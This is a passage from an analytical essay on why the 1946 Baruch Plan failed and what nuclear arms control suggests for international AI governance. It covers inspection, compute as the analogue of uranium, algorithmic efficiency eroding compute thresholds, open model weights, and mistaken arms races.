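Inspection caused a related problem. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help a rival attack. An agreement is possible only if a country can allow enough access to detect a secret programme without endangering itself. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman analysed this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), and Zaidi and Dafoe apply their analysis to 1946.

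In 1946 *d* was high because a single hidden plant could have produced a bomb, so the Americans wanted access to the whole of the Soviet Union. But *s* was low because the Soviet Union's best protection against an atomic attack was that American planners did not know where to aim. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the planners had immense difficulty choosing targets because they had so little intelligence. An inspector's map of Soviet mines and laboratories would have given them a list of targets.

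Stalin had other reasons to keep inspectors out. Foreigners travelling freely could have weakened his regime. The United States and its allies also dominated the UN, and Skobel'tsyn expected any international authority to be under American control in practice.

The UNAEC tried to make inspection less alarming. Its second report contained 21 proposals on how inspectors should behave, six of them on searching for secret plants, with rules about warrants and consent. The Soviet Union offered periodic visits to declared plants, refused to let inspectors live in the country, and said almost nothing about undeclared sites. These visits would have caught a state that diverted material from a known reactor but were unlikely to catch one with a hidden reactor.

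Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have told the Americans enough without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. That is convincing for 1946, but technology can change both how much monitoring reveals and how much it threatens the country being monitored. In the 1960s, satellites began to let each side count the other's missiles without sending anyone across the border, and the agreements of 1972 relied on them. Satellites could monitor missile silos, which are large and sit in the open, long before anyone could have monitored a small enrichment plant remotely.

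### Competing explanations

Stalin's determination to have a bomb is the simplest and probably the strongest explanation of the failure. He had started a crash programme in August 1945, and no one made him an offer good enough to test his resolve. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American bombs either. Gromyko was a loyal official, but his recollection fits the cables. Williams overstates how close Stalin was to a bomb during the talks. Stalin was still nearly three years away, and his first experimental reactor started up only days before the vote.

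American support for the plan was also weak. In July 1946 Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm. Baruch came to think that the United States could insist on its terms because, as Williams quotes him, "we've got it and they haven't". The army had shrunk so fast since the war that officials relied on the bomb to protect Europe. One historian cited by Wu thought that by January 1947 Soviet acceptance would have left the United States "naked". By then, both governments were negotiating largely to make the other take the blame for failure.

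Part of this American confidence came from secrecy. Groves based his twenty-year forecast partly on a secret Anglo-American effort to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that this effort controlled 97% of world output. Because it was secret, he did not give it as a reason for his forecast, and people who disagreed could not challenge him properly. Secrecy rules also kept those who knew more, such as Bush and Conant, from arguing their case. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that secrecy gives power to whoever controls the information, and recommend that governments get several independent views before making important decisions. This is one of their most useful lessons because it does not depend on one's view of Stalin.

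The dispute over the veto drew the most public attention but probably mattered least. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. A memorandum from the American delegation suggested that the treaty could get around the veto by widening the meaning of "armed attack", so that states could respond to preparations for atomic war under their existing right of self-defence. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control body might take some decisions by majority vote, but the Americans did not explore the offer. Wu blames Baruch for this, although Baruch had already resigned. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, the official Soviet reason for abstaining in 1946 was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. That objection would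 have remained even if Baruch had dropped his demand on the veto.

Confusion among American officials made things worse. Truman did not know how many bombs the United States had until Lilienthal told him in 1947, and he was visibly shocked. Secretary of War Stimson at one point wanted to trade atomic information for more liberal government in the Soviet Union, which Stalin would never have accepted. By September 1945, when he was about to retire, Stimson favoured a simple agreement among the great powers, but he explained it so poorly that some of the cabinet thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that reformers look for officials near retirement, who are freer to be idealistic. The drawback is that such officials may leave before they can act on their proposals, as Stimson did.

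Domestic politics also worked against international control. Congress was deciding who should control atomic energy at home while diplomats were working on control abroad, and the two debates became entangled. Conservatives who backed the military in the domestic debate tended to back it in the international one, and the scientists spent much of their energy on the domestic bill. In polls from September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long.

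Wu disagrees with Zaidi and Dafoe about how much better diplomacy could have achieved. Wu argues that American officials designed a plan that would work technically and gave little thought to whether Moscow could accept it, when they might have built the system around what each side needed. Wu also discusses the idea that Stalin might have admitted inspectors if the United States had recognised his control of Eastern Europe, but concedes that nobody can prove it. Zaidi and Dafoe think that clearer and better-informed policy would probably have failed too. Wu wrote in 1972, just after the first agreement to limit strategic arms, and without the Soviet documents that have since appeared. Those documents support Zaidi and Dafoe's view, though the Soviet record is still thin.

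### Could it have gone differently?

Zaidi and Dafoe's verdict is that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that there were more causes than it needed, so removing one would not have changed the result. They list five larger changes that might have:

1. The Soviet Union settles for a junior position in the world, perhaps because Stalin dies in autumn 1945 and his successors are more accommodating.
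2. The two countries have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
3. They are equal in both nuclear and conventional forces, so that a symmetrical bargain is easier to find.
4. Their leaders look much further ahead, or fear an arms race far more.
5. The United States stops the Soviet programme by force or threats.

The verdict is sound, but it is easy to read too much into it. As Zaidi and Dafoe say, the causes were connected. Stalin's fear of inspectors made staging harder, which weakened American support. If one cause had been different, several could therefore have disappeared together.

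Haydn Belfield, who has written on mistaken technology races, suggests that if the Americans had not rushed to build the bomb during the war, it might have arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, and control might have had a better chance. This mostly leaves the problem of inspection unsolved. Stalin's successors joined the IAEA and, in 1963, signed a partial test ban, but they went on resisting intrusive inspection. The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection of its nuclear missiles only in the treaty that took effect in 1988. A later bomb might also have come in the middle of an established Cold War, without the hopes for the UN that helped the plan in 1946.

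Later events better support the third change on the list. Wu observes that Soviet leaders disliked negotiating from a weaker position and delayed strategic arms talks until they had roughly caught up. The first limits came in 1972, when each side had something similar to give up.

### The preventive-war debate

The fifth change had serious supporters. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats the Baruch Plan as the gentler of two ways the United States might have turned its temporary monopoly into lasting control of the bomb. The harsher way was to threaten or carry out an attack before any rival could build a bomb. He attributes Stalin's refusal to the voting, because the Soviet Union and its allies would have been outnumbered in any UN body without a veto. The votes of 1946 and 1948 support this explanation.

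Generals such as Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Some civilians agreed. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or have American bombers destroy its atomic plants. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, often a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war. An audience member at one of his talks remembered him arguing for an attack while the Soviet Union was still defenceless, though that account is second-hand.

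Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack was against American principles. Others expected alliances and economic aid to contain the Soviet Union without a war. An attack might also have failed. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and did not know where the main Soviet plants were. The Soviet army, with about 175 divisions, could probably have occupied much of Europe in response, and millions would have died.

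The debate intensified after the Soviet test. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Truman briefly considered a strike in 1953 after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, but this must be a mistake, because he left office that January and the test was in August.

American officials who expected their nuclear monopoly to last for many years had little reason to make concessions, but also little reason to attack. Better intelligence about the Soviet programme might have pushed them towards an agreement or towards war. Zaidi and Dafoe reasonably want policymakers to be better informed, but in a case like this nobody could be sure that good information would lead to a peaceful decision.

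### What follows for AI

In 2025 and 2026 the Baruch Plan became a popular precedent among people who want an international halt or limit to advanced AI. One campaign group calls itself the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. In the usual telling, scientists warn the American government about a new technology, the president listens, and the United States, a few years ahead of its rivals, offers to hand the technology to an international body. The Soviet Union then blocks the plan in the Security Council. This account is accurate enough to show that a leading power can make such an offer, but it puts too much of the blame on the Soviet Union. It leaves out that Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946, and that the plan's stages would have required the weaker side to expose itself first in return for a promise.

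Promises of that kind have since become harder to believe. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia later invaded it. A government asked to stop developing AI before its rival does will probably think of Ukraine's experience sooner than the Baruch Plan.

The plan's failure is weak evidence that international control of AI is impossible. If several causes were each enough to make the plan fail, its failure doesn't show much about any one of them. With Stalin in power, the talks would probably have failed even if inspection had been easy. For the same reason, nobody can infer that the plan would have worked at a better time. The long record of treaties that Emery-Xu and colleagues surveyed is better evidence than one case from 1946, and it gives little reason for optimism.

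Some causes of the plan's failure were specific to the period, such as Stalin, the division of Europe and Baruch's personality. Staging and inspection are more general problems, and both would take a different form for AI.

Staging an agreement might be easier for AI. In 1946 only one side had bombs to give up, whereas several companies in the United States and China now train powerful models. They could all pause at once, for a short period at first, and start again if somebody cheated. Nobody would have to reveal everything before getting anything in return. But a developer that secretly kept training might gain a great deal from even a short pause, if Shulman and Armstrong were right about the value of a small lead.

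How much an AI inspection would give away depends on what inspectors need to see. Very large data centres are hard to hide, so a country that discloses their locations gives away much less than the Soviet Union would have by revealing its uranium mines. Checking what the chips are doing is more sensitive, because an inspector who can tell what kind of model a company is training might also learn how the company trains it, or get close enough to copy the weights. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, AI has a low *d* for finding the buildings and perhaps a high *d* for checking what happens in them. Engineers may be able to lower the second *d* with methods that confirm a few facts about a training run and conceal the rest.

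Wu's criticism of the American planners also applies here. They spent months working out what an effective system would need and hardly any time on what the Soviet Union could accept. Anyone drafting an AI agreement in Washington could avoid this mistake by asking early which parts American companies and officials would refuse if China had proposed them.

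## Uranium and the search for its AI counterpart

Since the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, nuclear control has depended mainly on monitoring material, because inspectors can weigh plutonium but cannot see what physicists know or what governments intend. People who want similar agreements for AI have therefore looked for an essential input that outsiders can find and count. Most have settled on compute, the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

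### Why states can control fissile material

Fissile material has four useful properties: it is necessary, hard to make, detectable and countable.

No nuclear bomb design works without fissile material, such as enriched uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites studies of proliferation which found that knowing how to design a weapon is often not enough to get one.

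The plants that make fissile material are very expensive. According to Ord, gaseous diffusion, one of the American methods of enrichment, took 27% of the Manhattan Project's budget, and 89% of that went to building the plant rather than running it. Enrichment has since become easier. After the war, small Soviet and American teams developed working centrifuges, which were about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. A centrifuge plant is easier to hide than Oak Ridge was, but it is still a specialised factory full of parts that few other industries need.

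Uranium and plutonium are also radioactive, so instruments can detect them at a border, and inspectors can use the radiation to work out what a sample contains.

Finally, a bomb needs kilograms of fissile material, which inspectors can account for by weight. The IAEA bases its accounts on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which one bomb might be made, allowing for losses in manufacture. A table published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives this as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the agency's warning that a significant quantity is not the same as critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

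The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium. About 80% of it was uranium-235, roughly twice today's significant quantity. The Nagasaki bomb used only about 6 kilograms of plutonium but produced a larger explosion. Bomb designs have improved in the eighty years since, but inspectors still measure nuclear material in kilograms.

### The uranium monopoly of 1945

During the war, the United States tried to control uranium while it was still in the ground. General Groves started a secret intelligence programme, the Murray Hill Area Project, to locate the world's uranium. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), the project's staff went through tens of thousands of documents, mostly in foreign languages, and collected information on more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up the rights to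 uranium and thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into another bomb material. To hide the purchases from Congress, the Manhattan Project paid tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account.

The most valuable uranium source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. Summerscales reports that its ore was typically 65% uranium and that officials had the mine removed from maps. In 1945 the Belgian government gave the trust exclusive rights to its output.

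Ord estimates that the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war. Groves claimed 97% in a December 1945 letter to the secretary of war, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (Groves, 1945), but he was counting only the output of countries already producing uranium. Of the large low-grade deposits that might be developed if cost were ignored, the trust's countries had only 35%, and the other 65% were in Russia and Argentina. Groves wrote that nobody could get complete control of the world's uranium, but he did not expect the Soviet Union to catch up soon. Its ore was so poor that it would probably stay in the ground "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

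The Soviet government disregarded them. Soviet planners had long treated uranium as a poor investment because it cost ten times as much to extract as any other metal. But *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) describes how the secret police took over the mines in 1944 and made prisoners work in them.

Mellor finds that a shortage of uranium did hold back the Soviet programme for the first few years after the war. In spring 1945 the secret police counted 430 tons of available ore. Ore from the first Soviet mine had contained at most about 4.5% uranium oxide. Even at that grade, the stock would have held less than twenty tons of uranium, whereas Groves thought an atomic project needed at least a hundred tons of uranium and thorium.

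The Soviet army had meanwhile occupied better deposits. Much of the early Soviet ore came from Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany, and Groves mentioned neither in his letter. The East German mines produced about 230,000 tonnes of uranium by 1990. Soviet troops also seized uranium that the Germans had already extracted, which the Soviet programme estimated brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. By 1948 the Soviet Union was mining enough uranium for industrial production.

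Nobody in Washington knew how much that was. Moscow was better informed about the Americans because Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent at the British embassy, had access to some of the trust's secrets. In the same year, Groves wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and skills to come close to duplicating the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following year.

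The trust probably delayed the Soviet bomb, so Groves was right to think that ore mattered. But he was wrong to treat a lead in cheap ore as a lead in all ore. The 97% figure described production at ordinary prices, and a government that badly wanted a bomb would pay far more. Uranium is common, and once prospectors had found more of it, governments concentrated instead on enrichment and plutonium separation, which require scarce industrial capacity to produce bomb material.

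### Data, algorithms, people and compute

AI models have three main technical ingredients: data to learn from, algorithms that specify how to learn, and compute to do the calculations. Ben Buchanan of CSET called these the "AI triad" in 2020. Skilled people produce and combine all three. The table compares fissile material with data, algorithms, compute, and skilled people.

| Input | Necessary? | Hard to make? | Detectable? | Countable? |
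|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes | Yes, it takes a specialised plant | Yes, it is radioactive | Yes, in kilograms |
| Data | Yes | Some is costly, but much is free online | No | Yes, but anyone can make more copies |
| Algorithms | Yes | Hard to invent, easy to copy | No | No |
| Skilled people | Yes | They take years to train | Yes, but their knowledge is not | Yes, but numbers reveal little |
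| Compute | Yes, in huge amounts for the strongest models | Yes, few companies can make the best chips | Large data centres are, single chips are not | Yes, in chips and in calculations |

Data does not work as a counterpart to uranium because so many people already have it. Developers take much of their training data from the public internet. They also pay people to label examples and grade answers, a business worth an estimated $5 billion in 2023, but anyone who gets a copy of that data can use it as well as the buyer can.

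An algorithm can fit in a short paper. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out in 2017, and Sastry and colleagues note that its inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had. An inspector watching the computers would have seen nothing unusual, and no government could have recalled the paper once it was public.

AI researchers are easier to find than algorithms. The consultants of 1946 considered tracking scientists but disliked the idea, and Shulman and Armstrong thought that AI inspectors might have to do it. But the number of researchers in a group is a poor guide to what it can do, because a few exceptional researchers may achieve more than several hundred others. Researchers can also change jobs, move abroad and teach. Controlling them effectively would require restricting their freedom more than most democracies would accept.

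Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for preferring compute, the remaining candidate. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power. It is excludable, meaning that a chip's owner can keep other people from using it. It is easy to measure. Finally, only a few companies can carry out some of the steps in making the chips.

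### How researchers came to focus on compute

In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong argued that AI would be hard to control partly because computers were everywhere. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous American essayist, made an early argument in the other direction in *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), which held that states could delay brain emulation by regulating chip plants. Brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, which would require far more computing power than anyone had. Branwen argued that this power would come only from more advanced chip plants, which were so expensive that there were few of them.

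The argument became more relevant to AI in general when deep learning began to use large numbers of graphics chips after 2010. Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang as one of the first to draw attention to compute's role in AI governance. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Hwang examined how chips and their supply chains affect what AI can do and who can use it. Two months later, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling about every three and a half months. If that growth continued, only rich organisations would be able to train the strongest models.

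CSET then studied the supply chain in detail. Its researchers, especially Saif Khan, showed how heavily China depended on the United States and a few allies for advanced chips and the machines that make them. Their main concern was preserving the advantage this gave the United States and its allies.

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of advanced chip-making equipment. The department cited nuclear weapons as something Chinese engineers might use the chips to design, not as a model for controlling the chips. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers a version with connections between chips just slow enough to fall under the limit. The government closed this loophole a year later.

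None of these arguments depended on a comparison with uranium. Amodei and Hernandez did not make one, and CSET's case rested on competition with China. The works Hatz cites for controlling chips the way states control fissile material all date from 2023 or later. The comparison therefore looks more like a later explanation of why compute is a good target than the way researchers found it. This makes the case for compute somewhat stronger, because it came from studying how AI works and doesn't depend on the comparison being a good one.

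### Are chips like uranium or like centrifuges?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. It says the amount of compute largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences the yield of a bomb. The parallel is weak, because the Nagasaki bomb produced a bigger explosion than the Hiroshima bomb with about a tenth as much fissile material.

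An appendix by Sastry and colleagues compares training a model to enriching uranium. Factories turn materials into chips, which are then used to train a model that may be above or below some level of capability. They concede that the comparison is inexact, since a chip does the processing rather than being the material processed. They suggest that a chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant.

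The better version of the analogy compares chips to centrifuges, since both can be used repeatedly to make new products. In this analogy, enriched uranium corresponds to a trained model's weights, and uranium ore corresponds to data, which is just as hard to monopolise in the long run.

The comparison fails at the last step. Stealing 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium leaves the owner with 25 kilograms less, but copying a model's weights gives the copier the whole model and leaves the owner's copy intact. Centrifuge controls work because every new bomb needs more centrifuge time, whereas a model needs to be trained only once, however many people use it.

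### General-purpose chips

Many critics object that chips have too many uses to be controlled like uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that states can control the nuclear supply chain without disrupting much of industry, which is not true of computing.

Advocates of compute governance reply that they would leave ordinary computing alone. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, specialised AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule about these chips would not affect phones, cars or games consoles. The share has surely grown since then, but the reply still answers the charge that compute governance means policing every computer.

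The same chips in a data centre might be used to design both medicines and nerve agents. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, see this as the main difference between AI and nuclear technology. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so in their view nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military work that AI lacks.

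The line between civilian and military uranium enrichment is less sharp than is sometimes claimed, because the centrifuges that make fuel for power stations can also make bomb material if their owner keeps feeding the uranium back through them. But inspectors can measure the share of uranium-235, a single number that rises as uranium becomes more useful for a bomb. AI has no such number, and the compute used in training is only a rough substitute. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) explains that governments use compute anyway because they want to decide which models to examine before training, but often learn what a model can do only afterwards.

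Counting chips is also harder because they survive their use. Unlike a tonne of uranium, which can end up in only one place, a thousand chips can do permitted work one year and forbidden work the next, so an inspector has to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with centrifuges, and they use "breakout time", the minimum time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

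A similar calculation is possible for AI. One of Nvidia's H100 chips does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about three months on 32,000 chips and nine and a half months on 10,000. An inspector who visited a 10,000-chip site twice a year would have a fair chance of catching such a run in progress, if a visit could reveal what the chips were doing. Belfield describes a proposal to send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with undeclared training, and the auditor would learn nothing about the content of its work.

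### How better algorithms erode a threshold

Better algorithms undermine a fixed threshold for language models as well as for computer vision. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with the true figure probably between five and fourteen months. In the table, a government sets a threshold at 10²⁶ operations, a common figure in AI regulation, and the compute needed to match a model at the threshold then halves every eight months. The third column gives the number of H100 chips that could do the work in ninety days. The fourth gives the number if chips also become twice as fast every two years.

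| Years after the rule | Operations needed | Chips of the original kind | Improved chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 500 | 130 |
| 6 | 2 × 10²³ | 60 | 8 |

In six years, a project that once filled a large data centre would fit on a shelf. This result is sensitive to the halving time. At fourteen months, the same developer would still need about 900 of the original chips, and at five months, one or two. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, which may not track how dangerous they are. But even in the slow case, thousands of organisations would be able to carry out a training run.

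Enrichment also became far more efficient after 1945, but nuclear control survived. Better centrifuges reduced the cost of making 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but a bomb still needed about that much, so inspectors could keep counting the same material. No known law sets a comparable minimum for the compute a dangerous model needs.

People who favour thresholds disagree about which way to move them. Belfield says governments intend the threshold to rise over time, so that it catches only the few largest models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that governments may have to monitor more and more compute because dangerous activities will need less of it, which implies a lower threshold. The right direction depends on the danger. If the main worry is that a model more capable than any before it will escape control, a rising threshold makes sense, because the largest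 runs are the ones to watch. But if the worry is that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, that ability remains just as dangerous when better models appear, and a rising threshold would stop covering models that have it.

Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls can mostly delay people from getting a capability rather than prevent it. They want governments to review thresholds at least once a year, and society to use the delay to build defences with the powerful models it can still supervise. This aim is reasonable but more modest than that of nuclear control, which has kept most states from getting a bomb at all.

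Belfield openly bases the case for these institutions on the assumption that the largest models will keep needing more compute. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, and Belfield cites a forecast that another jump of that size is possible by 2030. That jump would require tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Belfield says the case would be much weaker if progress continued without such projects, through better algorithms or by spreading the work among many sites.

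### How long the chip monopoly can last

Supporters of compute governance often claim that the chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, keeps a list of dual-use goods that could help a weapons programme. Sastry and colleagues, citing a 2019 paper by Doyle, report that each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in chip production have only one. Belfield writes that many steps have one to three manufacturers.

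Belfield concludes that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material, but the figures don't support so strong a conclusion. The figures count the makers of equipment and components, not the very few producers of enriched uranium or plutonium. The comparison does show that a handful of companies could stop the supply of new top-level chips, and that governments would have fewer firms to deal with than nuclear regulators do.

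AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI has no excludable input. The essay concedes that Taiwan's TSMC dominates the production of the most advanced chips, that TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and that Nvidia dominates chip design. But it considers this concentration temporary, because China has strong economic reasons to catch up. It also cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, and argues that better algorithms may make the best chips less important. Nuclear technology, by contrast, depends on finite and geographically concentrated raw materials.

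Groves got the last claim wrong. The lasting scarcity was in the industry that turns ore into bomb material. Advanced chips are scarce in the same way, because of the machines, skill and accumulated experience needed to make them, not because of geology. So the AI Frontiers essay is wrong to treat chips as different in principle, though its claim that the scarcity may not last is more defensible.

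Chips are a worse control point than enrichment in one respect. A government that starts making highly enriched uranium attracts suspicion because the material has few civilian uses, whereas building a domestic chip industry looks like ordinary industrial policy, and selling the chips can recover some of the cost. Sastry and colleagues observe that American export controls give other countries a reason to build a supply chain without American parts. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to mine poor ore, but had no commercial sales to help pay for the mines.

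Chips are also easier to smuggle than nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they give off no radiation, so border officials can't find them with passive detectors. *Superintelligence Strategy* has proved optimistic in arguing that governments can track chips and stop smuggling because chips are physical objects. Serial numbers, tamper-proof parts and a register of owners would help, but a register has to start while most chips are still easy to trace.

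The American controls have so far worked more like Groves's ore purchases than like a ban on proliferation. They slow Chinese companies down by making chips scarcer and more expensive. They are also negotiable. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. A similar arrangement for plutonium is hard to imagine, and the deal suggests that Washington still sees advanced chips partly as merchandise.

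An official who wanted to avoid Groves's mistake would ask how many chips China could make if cost did not matter, rather than how many it can make at a profit. Those chips might be slower, use more power and fail more often, but a state could make up for much of that by building more of them, just as Soviet miners made up for poor ore by digging more of it.

### Copied weights

The most serious objection is that chip controls do nothing about a model whose weights are already in circulation. Sastry and colleagues say that releasing a model's weights has no obvious nuclear parallel. Somebody who reads a bomb design still has to enrich uranium, while somebody who downloads weights can skip the expensive step of training. Klyman and Piliero add that once a developer has released a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading.

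One response is to protect model weights from theft. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND and says that in 2024 no AI company had reached level three, at which it could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Levels four and five, which are meant to withstand governments, might require help from intelligence agencies. Better security would make chip controls more effective, because anyone who could not steal the weights would have to pay to train a model. But it helps only with models whose developers want to keep the weights secret.

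Many developers publish their weights on purpose. As of late 2026, the best open models are only some months behind the private ones, and they come from Chinese companies, which the American chip controls were designed to hold back. A government that restricted the largest training runs by controlling compute might therefore delay a dangerous capability by less than a year, unless it also reached an agreement with the countries whose companies publish their models. The AI Frontiers essay adds that if open models are good enough for most business and military purposes, states will have much less reason to stockpile restricted chips.

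Controlling chips would still be somewhat useful even then. One copy of a model can run on modest hardware, but a million copies need a data centre, so whoever controls large data centres can limit what people do with AI on a large scale. This would help against dangers that require many copies, such as automated hacking of thousands of targets or a large workforce of AI researchers, but much less against one person asking a single copy how to make a pathogen.

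## Mistaken nuclear races and the AI arms race metaphor

Supporters of American chip controls often say that the United States is in a race with China and has to stay ahead. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield warns about such beliefs. In the 1940s and again in the 1950s, Americans rushed to build a weapon because they thought a totalitarian enemy might get it first, and both times the enemy decided against a crash programme. Belfield draws mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and on *The Doomsday Machine*, a memoir by the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg.

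### The feared German bomb

German chemists had discovered fission, and many Allied physicists were refugees who knew how good their former colleagues were. In early 1940 two of these refugees in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote the first technical memorandum on a practical bomb. They estimated that it would need only a pound or two of uranium-235, whereas an earlier published estimate had been in tons. They argued that no shelter could protect people from such a weapon, so Britain should start making one as soon as possible to deter a German bomb, even if Britain never meant to use its own to attack.

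In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full atomic bomb programme. Belfield gives three reasons. The physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected one to take three or four years to build, too long to affect the war. Raw materials and workers were short. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, could not rule out that a fission explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Three months later the Manhattan Project got top priority for supplies.

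Ord thinks the race was reasonable given what the Allies knew, and that the threat looks serious even in hindsight. Germany spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb, so it could have afforded a bomb. In April 1942 a German test reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American one did. Heisenberg later saw that this had been the moment to ask for a much larger programme, but the physicists did not, and an accident then wrecked the reactor. Germany's main weakness was a shortage of first-rate scientists. Half of its nuclear physicists who had been cited before 1933 had emigrated.

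The Allies did surprisingly little to find out how close Germany was to a bomb. They repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, but Ord finds hardly any spying on the German bomb programme until after the Normandy landings of June 1944. That autumn the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that there was no German bomb to deter and left Los Alamos. According to Ellsberg, Rotblat was the only scientist to resign, and officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why. A commenter on Belfield's essay noted that other scientists at Los Alamos had the same information and stayed. Better intelligence in 1942 might have kept the Manhattan Project small, but by 1944 it made almost no difference.

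### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. Two American missile tests failed the same year. In November the Gaither Report, written by a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned that the United States was falling behind. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred of these missiles by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, feared that a surprise attack would destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to retaliate. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks at RAND, and he and a colleague did not join its generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

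In 1961 new intelligence showed that the United States, not the Soviet Union, was ahead in missiles. Ellsberg recalls that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, all at one site, against about forty American ones. The declassified estimate from that September gave a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, which also contradicted the idea of a Soviet lead. Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Ellsberg concluded that Soviet leaders had passed up their only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States, so they could hardly be planning conquest as Hitler had.

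Belfield thinks the scare brought the American missile build-up forward by about five years. That estimate seems too high, because Eisenhower had given these missiles the highest priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. Belfield also accepts, in a reply to readers, that the build-up continued after 1961, when American officials knew the scare was unfounded. The scare probably made the programme faster and larger, but by then the armed forces, their contractors and many politicians had their own reasons to continue it.

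Correcting the mistake had risks too. In October 1961 the American official Roswell Gilpatric said in a speech that the United States was well ahead. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, and Soviet leaders took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. Belfield says the Soviets responded by testing the largest bomb ever exploded, but Khrushchev had announced that test before Gilpatric spoke. The suggestion that the speech contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later is more plausible.

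Belfield and readers of the essay mention other misjudgements, and they do not all point the same way.

| Case | What planners believed | What was true | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
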